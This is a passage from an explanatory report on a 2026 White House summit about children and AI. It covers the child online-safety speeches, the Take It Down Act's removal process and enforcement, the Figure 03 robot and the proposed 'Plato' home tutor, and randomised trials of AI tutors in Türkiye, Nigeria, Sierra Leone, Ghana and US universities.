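The other approach was to do without the internet. People from M50, a project that works with a laboratory at Arizona State University, described AI tools that run offline. In Sudan, which was not among the countries at the summit, ministries supply the curriculum and local information, and the AI system refers to that material instead of searching more widely. This keeps answers close to what pupils are supposed to learn and gives the ministries more control over them. But a model small enough to run on cheap local equipment is usually less capable than the large ones online, and someone has to visit or send new files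 to update it. Both approaches also need electricity, so the school in Kasungu had to have its solar panels first.

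## What did the summit say about protecting children online?

Press reports of the first day's panel on online safety name only one speaker, Sara Netanyahu, but several other guests talked about safety elsewhere in the programme. Most wanted technology companies to take more care and adults to guide children, but few described a particular rule or tool. The most detailed safety law connected with the summit was the Take It Down Act of 2025, which Melania Trump had campaigned for but did not mention in either of her published speeches.

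### What the speakers asked for

Netanyahu has worked for more than 20 years as a child psychologist for the city of Jerusalem. She told the panel that "children cannot navigate alone in a digital world" and need protection, guidance and a responsible adult. Israel National News reported that she spoke about the anxiety she sees in young patients during wartime, and about her sons, who she said had suffered "shaming and violence" because their father is prime minister. She asked leaders to condemn personal attacks on children, online or in person.

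Published accounts of Sara Netanyahu's speech include no law, product change or Israeli programme, although the headline of JNS's *Sara Netanyahu calls for stronger child protections online at global summit* (2026) suggests a policy proposal. Her argument could support anything from evening classes for parents to a ban on social media. She also wanted the responsible adult to ensure that the online space is "positive, ethical, and educational". A parent can supervise a child's phone, but only companies and regulators can do much about the online space as a whole.

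Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said children and their data must not become "grist for the digital mill", and that children need different rules online from adults. He also warned that badly designed rules could stifle innovation, restrict free expression and put officials in the place of parents. He urged every country to adopt "pro parent policies". The fullest account of his speech is Moms for Liberty's *Putting Children First in the Age of AI*, written by a guest from that conservative American parents' group.

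Mirabela Grădinaru, the partner of Romania's president, told the working session that she hoped for concrete projects on safe online practices and media education. She then introduced the two experts with her, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s de facto first lady Mirabela Grădinaru attends summit*. One was an executive at the automation company UiPath and the other ran a think tank on Romania's digital transformation, so neither seems to have come mainly for child protection.

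On the second day, Brigitte Macron warned about deepfakes, which use AI to show real people doing or saying things they did not. The Washington Times reported that she also wanted to keep children away from phones and other mobile devices, especially before the age of three, and to limit their use of social media. She made the clearest call at the summit for children to use less technology.

Marta Nawrocka of Poland made a point similar to Netanyahu's, that adults must not leave children alone in the digital world. She also asked creators of digital products to consider children's well-being when designing them, according to Polish Radio. That would make companies responsible for preventing some of the harm, instead of leaving parents to deal with it afterwards.

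### Which harms came up?

The published accounts of the summit cover some dangers much better than others.

| Harm | What speakers said about it |
|---|---|
| Sexual images and deepfakes | Macron warned about deepfakes in general; no reported remarks on sexual images |
| Contact by predators | Ferguson mentioned predatory behaviour online |
| Bullying and shaming | Netanyahu described attacks on her sons |
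| Compulsive use | Macron wanted limits on phones and social media |
| Dependence on chatbots | No reported remarks |
| Loss of privacy | Ferguson argued for separate rules on children's data |

No complete transcript of the safety panel has been published, and the lunch with companies was closed, so somebody may have raised the two missing subjects at either event. Even so, it is surprising that there is so little record of them.

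US officials already knew about the risks of chatbots. At an FTC workshop in June 2025, several speakers worried that chatbots could manipulate minors emotionally, according to Mondaq's *What to Expect From the FTC in Youth Privacy and Online Safety*. That September, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among them, and all four had representatives at the summit. In her speech, Melania Trump presented it as an advantage that an AI teacher is "always available" and responds to a child's emotional state. Those features could also make a child depend on the AI teacher, which would have to collect very personal data to work.

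Melania Trump named xAI among the "AI pioneers" at the summit, less than three months after a scandal over sexual images made by the company's chatbot, Grok. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn (2026) recounted on the technology blog Techdirt that, around the beginning of 2026, Grok would generate pictures of real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise undressed. People later sued xAI over such images.

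### How the Take It Down Act works

The Take It Down Act began with a case at a high school in October 2023. Classmates used "nudify" tools, which make fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs, on images from two students' social media profiles. The students' families asked Congress to act, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025). Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. Congress passed it on 28 April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May.

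The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, and this provision took effect immediately. The act also requires platforms to remove such images when a victim asks, and gave them a year to prepare (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025).

The criminal part of U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which it defines as intimate images, made or altered with AI or other software, that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if under 18. When the victim is a minor, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish is also a crime, which matters because blackmailers often threaten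 teenagers with pictures they never post. The Act leaves images that count as child pornography to older and harsher laws.

For a victim, removal works like this:

1. The victim finds the platform's reporting page. The platform has to advertise it clearly and explain it in plain language.
2. The victim, or someone authorised to act for them, sends a written request. It must contain a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a short statement that the victim believes in good faith that it was published without consent.
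3. The platform has to remove the image as soon as possible, and at most 48 hours after receiving a valid request. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of.
4. If the platform does not comply, the victim can report it to the FTC through a website set up for the purpose.
5. The FTC can then take action against the platform as it would over an unfair or deceptive business practice, and seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

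The duty applies to websites, apps and online services where users can post their own material, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick. Platforms do not have to search for images that nobody has reported. A victim whose picture has spread to several sites has to send a request to each one, and someone who crops the picture before reposting it may get around the rule on identical copies.

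The Act also punishes people for publishing a fake but not for making one, so a pupil who creates a nude image of a classmate and keeps it would not break this law. Neither would the company that supplied the tool, unless its own site publishes such images. The Act covers only intimate images, so a child could not use it to remove a deepfake that shows them shouting racist abuse, though Macron's warning about deepfakes would apply to that too.

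Jess Miers, a legal scholar, agrees that these images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The law's wording gives her some support. A platform that removes an image in good faith is safe from lawsuits over the removal, even if the image turns out to be lawful, while a platform that leaves it up risks a large penalty. With only 48 hours to decide, a cautious company will probably delete anything doubtful, and people could exploit that to remove pictures they merely dislike. This seems a real flaw, but a longer deadline would also do harm, since an image can spread through a whole school in an afternoon.

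### Enforcement up to December 2026

The FTC began enforcing the removal rules on 19 May 2026, eight weeks after the summit. A week before enforcement began, Ferguson wrote to 15 companies to remind them of the deadline (FTC, 2026). They included Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and X, which had all sent representatives to the summit.

His letters also asked for steps the law does not require. According to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, he wanted platforms to tell people what had happened to their requests and to explain any refusal. He also asked them to consider hashing, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint so that software can recognise it if someone uploads it again. Platforms could share these fingerprints with child protection organisations. Hashing would spare victims from having to make some repeat requests.

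Soon after enforcement began, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. In the letters, it said the companies appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal, but that this was not a formal finding.

Orrick described enforcement as "in full swing" in June, but most of the FTC's visible work since then has been public education. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it scheduled a session for librarians in December, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). As of early December, it does not seem to have announced a lawsuit against a platform under the removal rules. Companies may be complying, or the agency may still be investigating, since these cases often take more than a few months to build.

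Minnesota's new law aims to ban nudification tools themselves. xAI sued in July 2026 to have a court block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun both these apps and Grok, but considers xAI's case a good one because the ban is so broad.

### France and age limits

The Take It Down Act helps a child after someone has posted an image, whereas France has been trying to keep children under 15 off social media altogether. In January 2026 the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, voted for a bill to ban them from it. President Emmanuel Macron wanted the ban to begin with the new school year in September. The bill was before the Senate when his wife spoke at the White House.

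France had already tried a milder version, a 2023 law that required platforms to get a parent's consent before a child under 15 could open an account. It never took effect because it conflicted with European Union law. The EU sets most of the rules for very large platforms, so a member country cannot easily impose its own duties on them. Other governments at the summit face the same difficulty. Lithuania's justice minister told her German counterpart that children's safety online needs common European solutions, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Justice's *Rita Tamašunienė*.

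The United States has no national minimum age for social media. Its main federal rule on children's privacy requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13, which is why many platforms set 13 as their minimum age. A ban like the French one would be stricter because parents could not waive it. It would also require platforms to check ages, and therefore to collect more information about every user.

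Ferguson's warning about officials replacing parents could apply to this kind of law, although he did not name France in the published part of his speech. He and Brigitte Macron both wanted children to be safer but disagreed about how much of the decision should be left to families. There is no sign that the summit discussed this disagreement.

### Did promoting technology push safety aside?

Before the summit, Zweifel-Keegan argued that the coalition was likely to move the conversation "away from guardrails and toward the embrace of new technologies", because the White House presented AI, robotics and blockchain as ways to build children's curiosity, intellectual freedom and understanding of AI. He still expected Melania Trump to talk about the Take It Down Act, so in that respect she said less about safety than he had predicted.

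Her remarks at the summit differed from her earlier campaigning. At a roundtable in Congress in March 2025, she called it "heartbreaking" to watch teenagers, especially girls, struggle with malicious content such as deepfakes, according to the White House. In June 2025 she sent a message to the FTC's workshop on how technology companies exploit children's attention. The White House's *First Lady Melania Trump’s Message to Federal Trade Commission* (2025) quotes her promise to "lean on tech executives in the private sector to do their part". At the State Department in March 2026, she praised the companies as a "concentration of excellence", and her prepared text did not mention safety or protection.

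She said more about it the next day, telling the roundtable that "we must balance our tech optimism with caution" and that children's safety was "always paramount". But these comments and her invitation to draft protective laws were a brief part of a speech mainly about other subjects, and she did not say what caution would mean in practice.

Safety had a larger place in the programme than in Melania Trump's speeches. It was the subject of one panel in four, and the six example policies that the White House offered to members included tools for reporting online harm and child safety protocols. The Moms for Liberty guest had expected a meeting about competition and came away believing that "every speaker" had returned to protecting children. That is an exaggeration, and her group was likely to notice those passages most. Still, she heard Linda McMahon say that AI must have guardrails, a word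 Zweifel-Keegan also used.

Zweifel-Keegan was mostly right about the coalition. Many guests cared about safety but mainly discussed it in terms of principles, while those who promoted technology could point to working platforms, school subjects and a room full of products. His view would be wrong if applied to the US government as a whole, because the FTC later enforced the Take It Down Act and publicly thanked the first lady for it.

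First spouses gave safety more time at other meetings. Brigitte Macron hosted a discussion on protecting children in the age of AI during the G7 summit in June, and Emine Erdoğan of Türkiye hosted one at the NATO summit in Ankara in July. In Ankara, Olena Zelenska described how Russian intelligence services use games and popular platforms to recruit Ukrainian teenagers to carry out crimes and terrorist attacks. Ukrainian police and security agencies had uncovered 325 attempts in two years, according to the Summit of First Ladies and Gentlemen's *NATO spouses discuss children's digital safety in Ankara*, and the country had responded with awareness campaigns in schools and new reporting tools. Her account was much more specific than anything reported from the safety panel at the Washington summit, where the organisers had put her in the session on AI in education.

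## Why did a humanoid robot appear, and what was proposed?

Melania Trump brought a humanoid robot to the roundtable on 25 March to illustrate a prediction that AI would soon move from phones into humanoid machines. She then asked her guests to imagine one teaching children at home. She announced no product, trial, budget or date. *Robot joins Melania Trump at White House event to tout AI teachers* (Erickson, 2026) called the teacher "hypothetical".

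### What Figure 03 did

The robot, Figure 03, walked slowly beside Melania Trump along a red carpet. She paused just outside the East Room while it walked around the panellists' table to the middle of the room. In a female voice, it thanked the first lady for the invitation, called the coalition a "historic movement" and welcomed the guests in English and ten other languages. The robot then left the way it had come, the Associated Press reported, and she began her speech.

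The Washington Examiner's *‘Figure 03’ AI robot joins Melania Trump at White House summit* lists the other languages as Bengali, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese, Hebrew, Slovene, Ukrainian and Georgian. All but Japanese are languages of countries Melania Trump had greeted the day before. CNN (2026) described the robot's walk as tentative and its pronunciation as perfect, and reported that the audience stood in silence taking photographs.

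Brett Adcock, chief executive of Figure, which made the robot, said it was the first humanoid robot in the White House. Gizmodo's *Was This Really the First Humanoid Robot at the White House?* found this plausible. Barack Obama met Honda's Asimo robot, but in Tokyo. The closest precedent was a toy on wheels that Ronald Reagan received during a 1987 visit to Indiana, and he may never have taken it to Washington.

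National pride was probably one reason for inviting the robot. The White House put "American-Built Humanoid" in the headline of its announcement, at a time when China was showing off its own humanoid robots. Dozens of foreign visitors saw an American one, and Figure got valuable publicity.

### Was anyone controlling it?

Adcock also posted that the robot was "fully autonomous", according to San Francisco Download's *Humanoid Robot Makes History Walking at the White House* (2026). That may just mean it balanced and navigated without an operator. Somebody almost certainly wrote the greeting beforehand, since it named the event and the languages suited the guest list. Figure's staff may also have set the route in advance.

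Remote control is harder to rule out, because no public source establishes how Figure operated its robot at the White House. Fortune (2025) reported that remote operators were apparently controlling some of the humanoid robots that mingled with guests at a 2024 Tesla event, and that Tesla had not advertised this. That isn't evidence about Figure, which had already shown its robots doing harder things without an operator.

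### What Figure built it to do

Figure introduced the robot in October 2025 to help with household chores such as laundry, cleaning and washing dishes. It is 5 feet 8 inches (173 cm) tall and weighs about 135 pounds (61 kg), according to NBC News' *Melania Trump walks side by side with humanoid robot*. Its AI model, Helix, turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements.

In the launch announcement, Figure described cameras in the robot's palms and fingertip sensors that could detect a paperclip. It had also added a more powerful speaker and moved the microphone to make conversation easier. A robot tutor would need these audio improvements, but Figure did not list teaching among the robot's purposes.

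Figure 03's abilities grew quickly during 2026. In January, Figure published a demonstration, *Introducing Helix 02*, in which the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 separate actions without human help. By the time of the summit, the company had also shown it tidying a living room.

In September, Figure tested a newer model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model that had not trained on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

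The marking was strict. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, an article from the technology news service of the Chinese company Tencent, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. But Figure had already trained the model on these three chores elsewhere, so the robots were doing familiar work in unfamiliar houses. None of the chores involved teaching.

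### A home teacher called "Plato"

Melania Trump named her imaginary teacher Plato. It would teach literature, science, art, philosophy, mathematics and history "in the comfort of your home". It would always be patient and available, and would adapt during the lesson to a pupil's pace, prior knowledge and "even emotional state". She predicted that children would become better at critical thinking and independent reasoning, a claim that only trials of AI tutors can test. She also said they would have more time for friends, sport and other interests.

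Most of what she described is software, and a good deal of it already existed.

| Part of the proposal | AI tutor on a screen in 2026 | What a body would add |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining any school subject | Possible with an ordinary chatbot | Very little |
| Adapting to pace and prior knowledge | Possible if the program keeps a record of the pupil's work | A view of work on paper, which a phone camera can also give |
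| Constant patience and availability | Possible | Nothing, and a robot has to stop to recharge |
| Responding to emotions | Possible but unreliable, using words, voice or face | A view of posture and movement |
| More time for friends and sport | Only if children learn faster | Help with chores |

Reading emotions is the least certain part. A child who frowns at a page may be bored, upset or thinking hard, and a program that detects only the frown may misread the cause. Figure's published household tests do not cover reading emotions. The robot also has no face, so it could not smile at a child who got something right.

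As for free time, Figure 03 is currently more likely to provide it by folding towels than by teaching philosophy.

### Does a teacher need a body?

She argued for the human form on the grounds that people have designed their surroundings for themselves, so "humanoid systems are uniquely suited to navigate and operate within our world". This is a good reason to give a household robot legs and hands, because it has to deal with stairs, door handles and dishwashers. The argument is weak for a robot that teaches history or algebra, since a child can carry a tablet to the kitchen table.

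Melania Trump could have made a stronger case for Plato by pointing to teaching that involves a body, such as guiding a small child's grip on a pencil, setting up a science experiment or demonstrating how to throw a ball. She could also have argued that a machine in the room might hold a young child's attention better than a voice from a screen. She made neither argument, and the subjects she listed were mostly ones that children can study from text, speech and pictures.

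*US Firm's Humanoid Robot Teaching Assistant to Support 500 Students in 2026* (Jungco, 2026) reported in June that Realbotix, a different American company, was bringing a humanoid robot and a system called Optio to a New York school district to see how they could support learning in class. The robot's role as a school assistant is more modest than Plato's. To find out whether the robot's body helps, the district would have to compare pupils who use the robot with others who use similar software on a screen.

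### Cost, safety and privacy

Figure 03 is priced at $24,760, according to Particle.news' *Melania Trump Debuts Figure AI Humanoid at White House Education Summit*. That is about as much as a $20-a-month chatbot subscription would cost over a century. Figure expects its costs to fall as it makes more robots, but its first production line can make at most 12,000 a year, or about one for every 4,000 public school pupils in the United States. The robot's charging stand draws two kilowatts, which would be a serious load for a solar-powered school like the one in Kasungu.

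To make the robot safer at home, Figure covered it in soft textiles and put foam where it might pinch someone. It also reported that the battery had passed UN38.3, but that is a standard for transporting lithium batteries and does not show how the robot behaves around a toddler. The robot weighs as much as a small adult and could hurt a child by falling over.

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, made a more serious allegation when he sued the company for wrongful dismissal in November 2025. He claimed that it fired him after he warned executives that its robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). Figure denies the claims and says it dismissed him for poor performance. The case was still pending during the summit. The White House can't be expected to settle such a dispute, but the allegation was a reason to be careful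 about presenting the robot in connection with children.

Privacy would be hard to protect even if the robot never touched anyone. To judge a pupil's emotional state, Plato would have to watch and listen to the child for long periods. Figure 03 has cameras and a microphone, and the fleet can wirelessly upload terabytes of data "for continuous learning and improvement". This data can help a robot learn chores such as stacking plates, but in a home tutor the same system could collect recordings of a child crying over homework, or of a visiting friend whose parents had not consented. Figure's launch announcement gives no rules for recordings of children.

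Existing law covers this only in part. The European Union bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and other educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. France, Poland and several other countries at the summit must apply that ban. It probably wouldn't cover an AI tutor in a private home, even if the child and the lesson were the same.

### Would robots replace teachers?

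Some coverage went further than the speech. AlterNet's *Melania Trump photo-op shows robot teacher has 'more personality' than her* (2026) described "an AI robot that could replace teachers", and CNN reported that Melania Trump wanted such robots to become permanent fixtures in American classrooms. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, said she had "launched an initiative to replace human teachers" with robots.

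She did not launch such an initiative. In her published speech, she did not use the words "teacher" or "classroom", and she mentioned school only once, when she said children would have time for "interests beyond school", which implies that they would still go to school. In its summary, the White House called humanoid educators "at-home tools for students".

Even so, the critics had some grounds for concern. The first lady called the machine an educator and did not say what human teachers would still do. Linda McMahon, seated in the front row, was carrying out the president's plan to shrink the Department of Education. The first lady could easily have added a sentence about the continuing need for teachers.

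Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, called the event "every parent's nightmare", according to Particle.news. She gave fuller reasons in May in *Melania Trump’s robot reveals what this administration really thinks of children* (Weingarten, 2026), arguing that teaching is much more than passing on information. Her examples included a teacher in Minnesota who keeps a beanbag chair in her classroom because a homeless pupil sometimes needs a safe place to rest, and one in Kansas who steps into the hallway to help a ten-year-old calm down. Plato would do neither, which is a strong objection to any plan to replace schools but a weaker one to a tutor that a child uses at home after school.

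Weingarten also claimed that the event was about making education easier to sell and control. She cited the speech's emphasis on economic growth and its praise for technology companies. Both show that the first lady was thinking about business, but neither shows a plan to take over public schools.

The National Education Association, the other large teachers' union, described what had happened more carefully. Its president, Becky Pringle, accurately said that Melania Trump had "advocated for students to be taught by artificial intelligence". In the statement from NEA (2026), Pringle accepted that AI could improve learning if it came with strong safeguards for safety, privacy and the environment. She wanted educators to lead the decisions, and pointed out that on the day of the roundtable President Trump had named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other technology executives to a panel advising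 him on AI.

Academics and religious leaders also worried that humanoid educators could weaken learning and pupils' relationships with their teachers, Particle.news reported. Senator Bernie Sanders responded, "Call me a radical, but NO." He wanted the country to attract the best people into teaching and pay them decent wages, according to Common Dreams (2026). California Governor Gavin Newsom's office also rejected the idea.

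The AFT later took a harder line on AI in general. On 27 May, Weingarten called for restrictions on AI tools meant for students and for much less use of digital technology in class (Sparks, 2026). A year earlier, the union had wanted "a seat at the table" with the companies that make these tools. It still supports training for teachers who use AI themselves.

The White House does not seem to have answered the unions or Sanders directly. The nearest thing to a reply was Melania Trump's remark in January, before the summit, that AI can generate images and information but "only humans can generate meaning and purpose" (Giella, 2026, *Melania Trump details "super intelligence" initiative for American students*). McMahon's remarks at the working session were more cautious and closer to what the unions wanted to hear.

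## Does research support the claims made for AI tutors?

Melania Trump said at the roundtable that children with a tutor like Plato would "predictably" develop "deeper critical thinking and independent reasoning abilities", according to the White House. For that to be true, pupils would have to score higher, keep their advantage when they work without the AI, and reason better on their own. There is good evidence that pupils score higher while an AI is helping them. Several trials also found gains on later tests taken without AI, mostly where the tool made pupils do the thinking and a teacher was in charge. Hardly anyone has tested whether schoolchildren reason better afterwards.

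### How researchers measure a gain

The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign students at random to use an AI tutor or not, so the groups should be similar at the start. Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around the average.

Suppose the standard deviation in an English test is 10 marks. A gain of 0.3 SD is then three marks. If the marks follow a bell curve, a pupil in the middle would move up to about the 62nd percentile, overtaking roughly 12 of every 100 pupils.

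Few school programmes have an effect that large. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a median effect of 0.10 standard deviations across 747 randomised trials in education.

### Better practice, worse tests

The clearest warning comes from a trial in Türkiye, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils practised maths in three groups. One group used a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. Another used a version with safeguards, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the university behind the study. The third practised without AI. All the pupils then took a test without AI.

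KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Pupils with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems, but did about as well on the test as those who had worked alone. The hints prevented the harm but did not produce a lasting gain, so a school that judged either product by practice scores would have overestimated how much its pupils had learned.

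A pupil who struggles with an equation has to remember a method, choose a step and notice mistakes, and that effort builds the skill. If a chatbot supplies the solution, the written answer looks just as good, but the pupil has made little of that effort.

Contractor and Reyes turn this idea into a simple economic model, in which a student's effort in reading and writing produces both knowledge and an essay. An AI that explains things makes each hour of reading more productive. An AI that writes the essay removes much of the reward for effort, because the essay will be good anyway. Whether students learn more overall depends on which effect is larger.

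Contractor and Reyes summarise a trial that found the same gap between practice and learning among 69 beginner programmers aged 10 to 17. Those given OpenAI's Codex, an early programming model, performed 1.67 standard deviations better during training. On a test without it immediately afterwards, they did no better than the others, though they may have been somewhat better at modifying code a week later.

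*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found similar signs outside experiments, using millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. According to its subtitle, generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and "the knowledge they build". The paper also describes three experiments by other researchers in which AI improved people's performance in maths and reading but made them less persistent when they later worked alone.

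### What hints, limits and teachers change

Designers can make it harder for pupils to skip the work by having an AI tutor wait until they have tried the problem, reveal one step at a time or withhold the final answer. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. Encouraging learners to use it as a tutor raised later test scores in four. In Türkiye, the difference between the hint version and the ordinary chatbot was 0.18 standard deviations.

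Advising students on how to use a chatbot is less reliable than building limits into the software. Written guidance improved test scores by 0.22 standard deviations in one of the six experiments. In another, it led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam results.

Human supervision seems to help too. Langreo (2026), in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, reported on emerging research that identified a human tutor's involvement as a key factor. In one trial, human tutors supervised Google's LearnLM model during online maths sessions with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. The researchers' favourable conclusion is the title of their paper, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Eedi, the company that runs the maths platform, announced a second trial with 1,525 pupils (*Launched*).

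Plato would lack this supervision unless a parent provided it. A parent may not notice when a child is getting answers instead of learning, especially in a subject the parent doesn't know well.

### Trials in Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Ghana

Some of the most encouraging results for schoolchildren come from three African countries that Melania Trump greeted at the summit. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, tested an after-school English programme in Benin City, Nigeria. The pupils, typically 15 years old, came from nine public schools and could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, in which they worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Teachers gave them a first prompt that set the chatbot up as a tutor, then walked around to keep them on task.

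On a paper test taken without AI, pupils who had won a place in the programme by lottery scored 0.31 standard deviations (SD) higher than those who had not. This slightly overstates the gain in English, because the test also covered AI and digital skills. The gain in English alone was 0.24 SD. On the school's own end-of-term English exam, it was 0.21 SD. This is perhaps the most persuasive result, because the exam covered the whole year's work and the researchers did not write it.

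But the pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons. The trial therefore compared up to 18 hours of extra, supervised English practice with none, and pupils would probably have made some of the same gain by spending those hours with a textbook.

Many pupils also missed the final test. Of the 657 who won places, 422 (64%) took it, compared with 337 (50%) of the 671 in the other group. De Simone and colleagues adjusted for earlier exam results, but the pupils who took the test could still have differed in motivation between the groups. Reviewers at the World Bank, San Martin and Sajid (2025), reran the paper's code and reproduced all its tables and charts. That makes calculation errors unlikely but does not solve either problem.

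Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with a fairer comparison. Google and its partner Fab AI enrolled 1,763 pupils from 48 maths classes and assigned half the classes to use Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had ordinary lessons on the same timetable, and both groups' teachers received the same training. Gemini ran in Guided Learning mode, which asks pupils questions, and it gave direct solutions in only about 2% of its messages.

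The Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead, but the margin of error was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true benefit could be very small or larger than in Nigeria. Google was testing its own product, which is a reason for caution, although it published its plan in advance and hired an outside organisation to write and run the tests.

Both teams also converted their results into years of schooling, getting 1.5 to 2 years in Nigeria and 1.2 to 1.7 in Sierra Leone. These numbers are large because pupils in poorer countries typically improve so little in a year, by about 0.15 to 0.21 SD on Google's figures, not because pupils got through a year's curriculum in a few weeks. De Simone and colleagues also estimated that a full year of the programme could add between 1.2 and 2.2 SD. That assumes every extra session would help as much as the earlier ones, which seems very optimistic.

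In both countries, pupils who were already doing well gained most. In Sierra Leone, a pupil one standard deviation below the average gained only about 0.06 SD, by a rough calculation from Google's results. The Nigerian programme helped pupils at every level, but those from better-off homes benefited more, possibly because some of the poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before. AI raised average scores in these two trials but also widened the gap between pupils, although Linda McMahon had told the working session that it could be an equaliser.

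In Ghana, pupils who could use an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations more than those without access, according to De Simone and colleagues. Extra practice time may again explain part of the difference.

These trials tested particular tools, not national programmes, though Sierra Leone's education ministry supported Google's trial. None covered Estonia's AI Leap, Ukraine's Mriia or the new AI subject in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati subject will be hard to evaluate because all public schools introduced it in the same year, leaving no similar schools for comparison. Marks in maths or English would also be the wrong way to judge lessons about AI.

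### University students

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with a Harvard physics class in which experienced instructors had students solve problems together and gave them feedback. This was a harder test for AI than most school trials. The 194 undergraduates studied one topic with the AI and another in class, and the groups swapped in the second week. Students learned more in less time with the AI.

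The tutor was set up very differently from an ordinary chatbot. KQED reported that Gregory Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for the class, and that it was instructed to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. The result shows how good a carefully prepared lesson can be, but the study covered two physics topics, and Harvard students are unusually good at studying on their own.

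In the largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters. They helped instructors design AI tools for their own classes instead of choosing one product for everyone. The tools included coaches that ask questions, exam practice and simulated people for students to interview. In supervised exams without AI, scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analysed individual students and by 0.26 when they analysed whole classes. Students did not become noticeably more engaged or more satisfied with their courses.

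Li and colleagues think their results were better than those of earlier studies because instructors knew what their students needed. That is plausible, but they did not compare the instructors' tools with a standard tool and could not tell which designs worked best.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two new studies. In one, an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades. In the other, a little maths practice with an AI tutor may have helped struggling middle school pupils.

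Researchers also disagree about whether AI can match a good human tutor. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that AI and expert human tutors produced equivalent gains in a study of 2,383 people practising for the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate courses. One AI tutor cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human. But Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* concludes that AI maths teaching is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. A somewhat weaker AI tutor may still be worth having for families and schools that cannot afford a human one.

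### Do students reason better on their own?

The nearest thing to a test of Melania Trump's prediction is Contractor and Reyes's own experiment with 211 American undergraduates. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Some could use ChatGPT without special limits and the others could not use it. A week later, they all wrote another essay on the same subject without AI. The essay questions asked them to analyse how ideas were connected and support an argument with evidence, which is much closer to critical thinking than a multiple-choice test is.

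A week later, students who had been allowed AI wrote essays that were 0.24 standard deviations better than those of students who had not. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve, so the result is suggestive but not firm. The students allowed AI improved most in their use of evidence and examples.

How students used the AI seemed to matter. Those who had it write for them handed in first essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but that advantage was gone a week later. Students who mostly asked for explanations kept more of what they had gained on the knowledge tests. But the comparison is weak, because the students chose how to use the tool and probably only six or seven relied on it purely to do the work.

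Even a firm result would not confirm the claim in Melania Trump's speech. These students reasoned a little better about a subject they had studied with AI, but she was talking about a general ability, which should also show when a child meets a new subject or a misleading argument. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found that the evidence was especially thin on whether learners can apply what they learned to something new or remember it much later.

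Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) discusses the trial in Sierra Leone under a heading about protecting critical thinking. Requests for solutions fell from 25% of pupils' questions in the first week to 10% by the last. This is a good sign that pupils were learning to use the tool well. But they were working in pairs on lessons their teachers had planned, so the drop does not show how they would reason alone.

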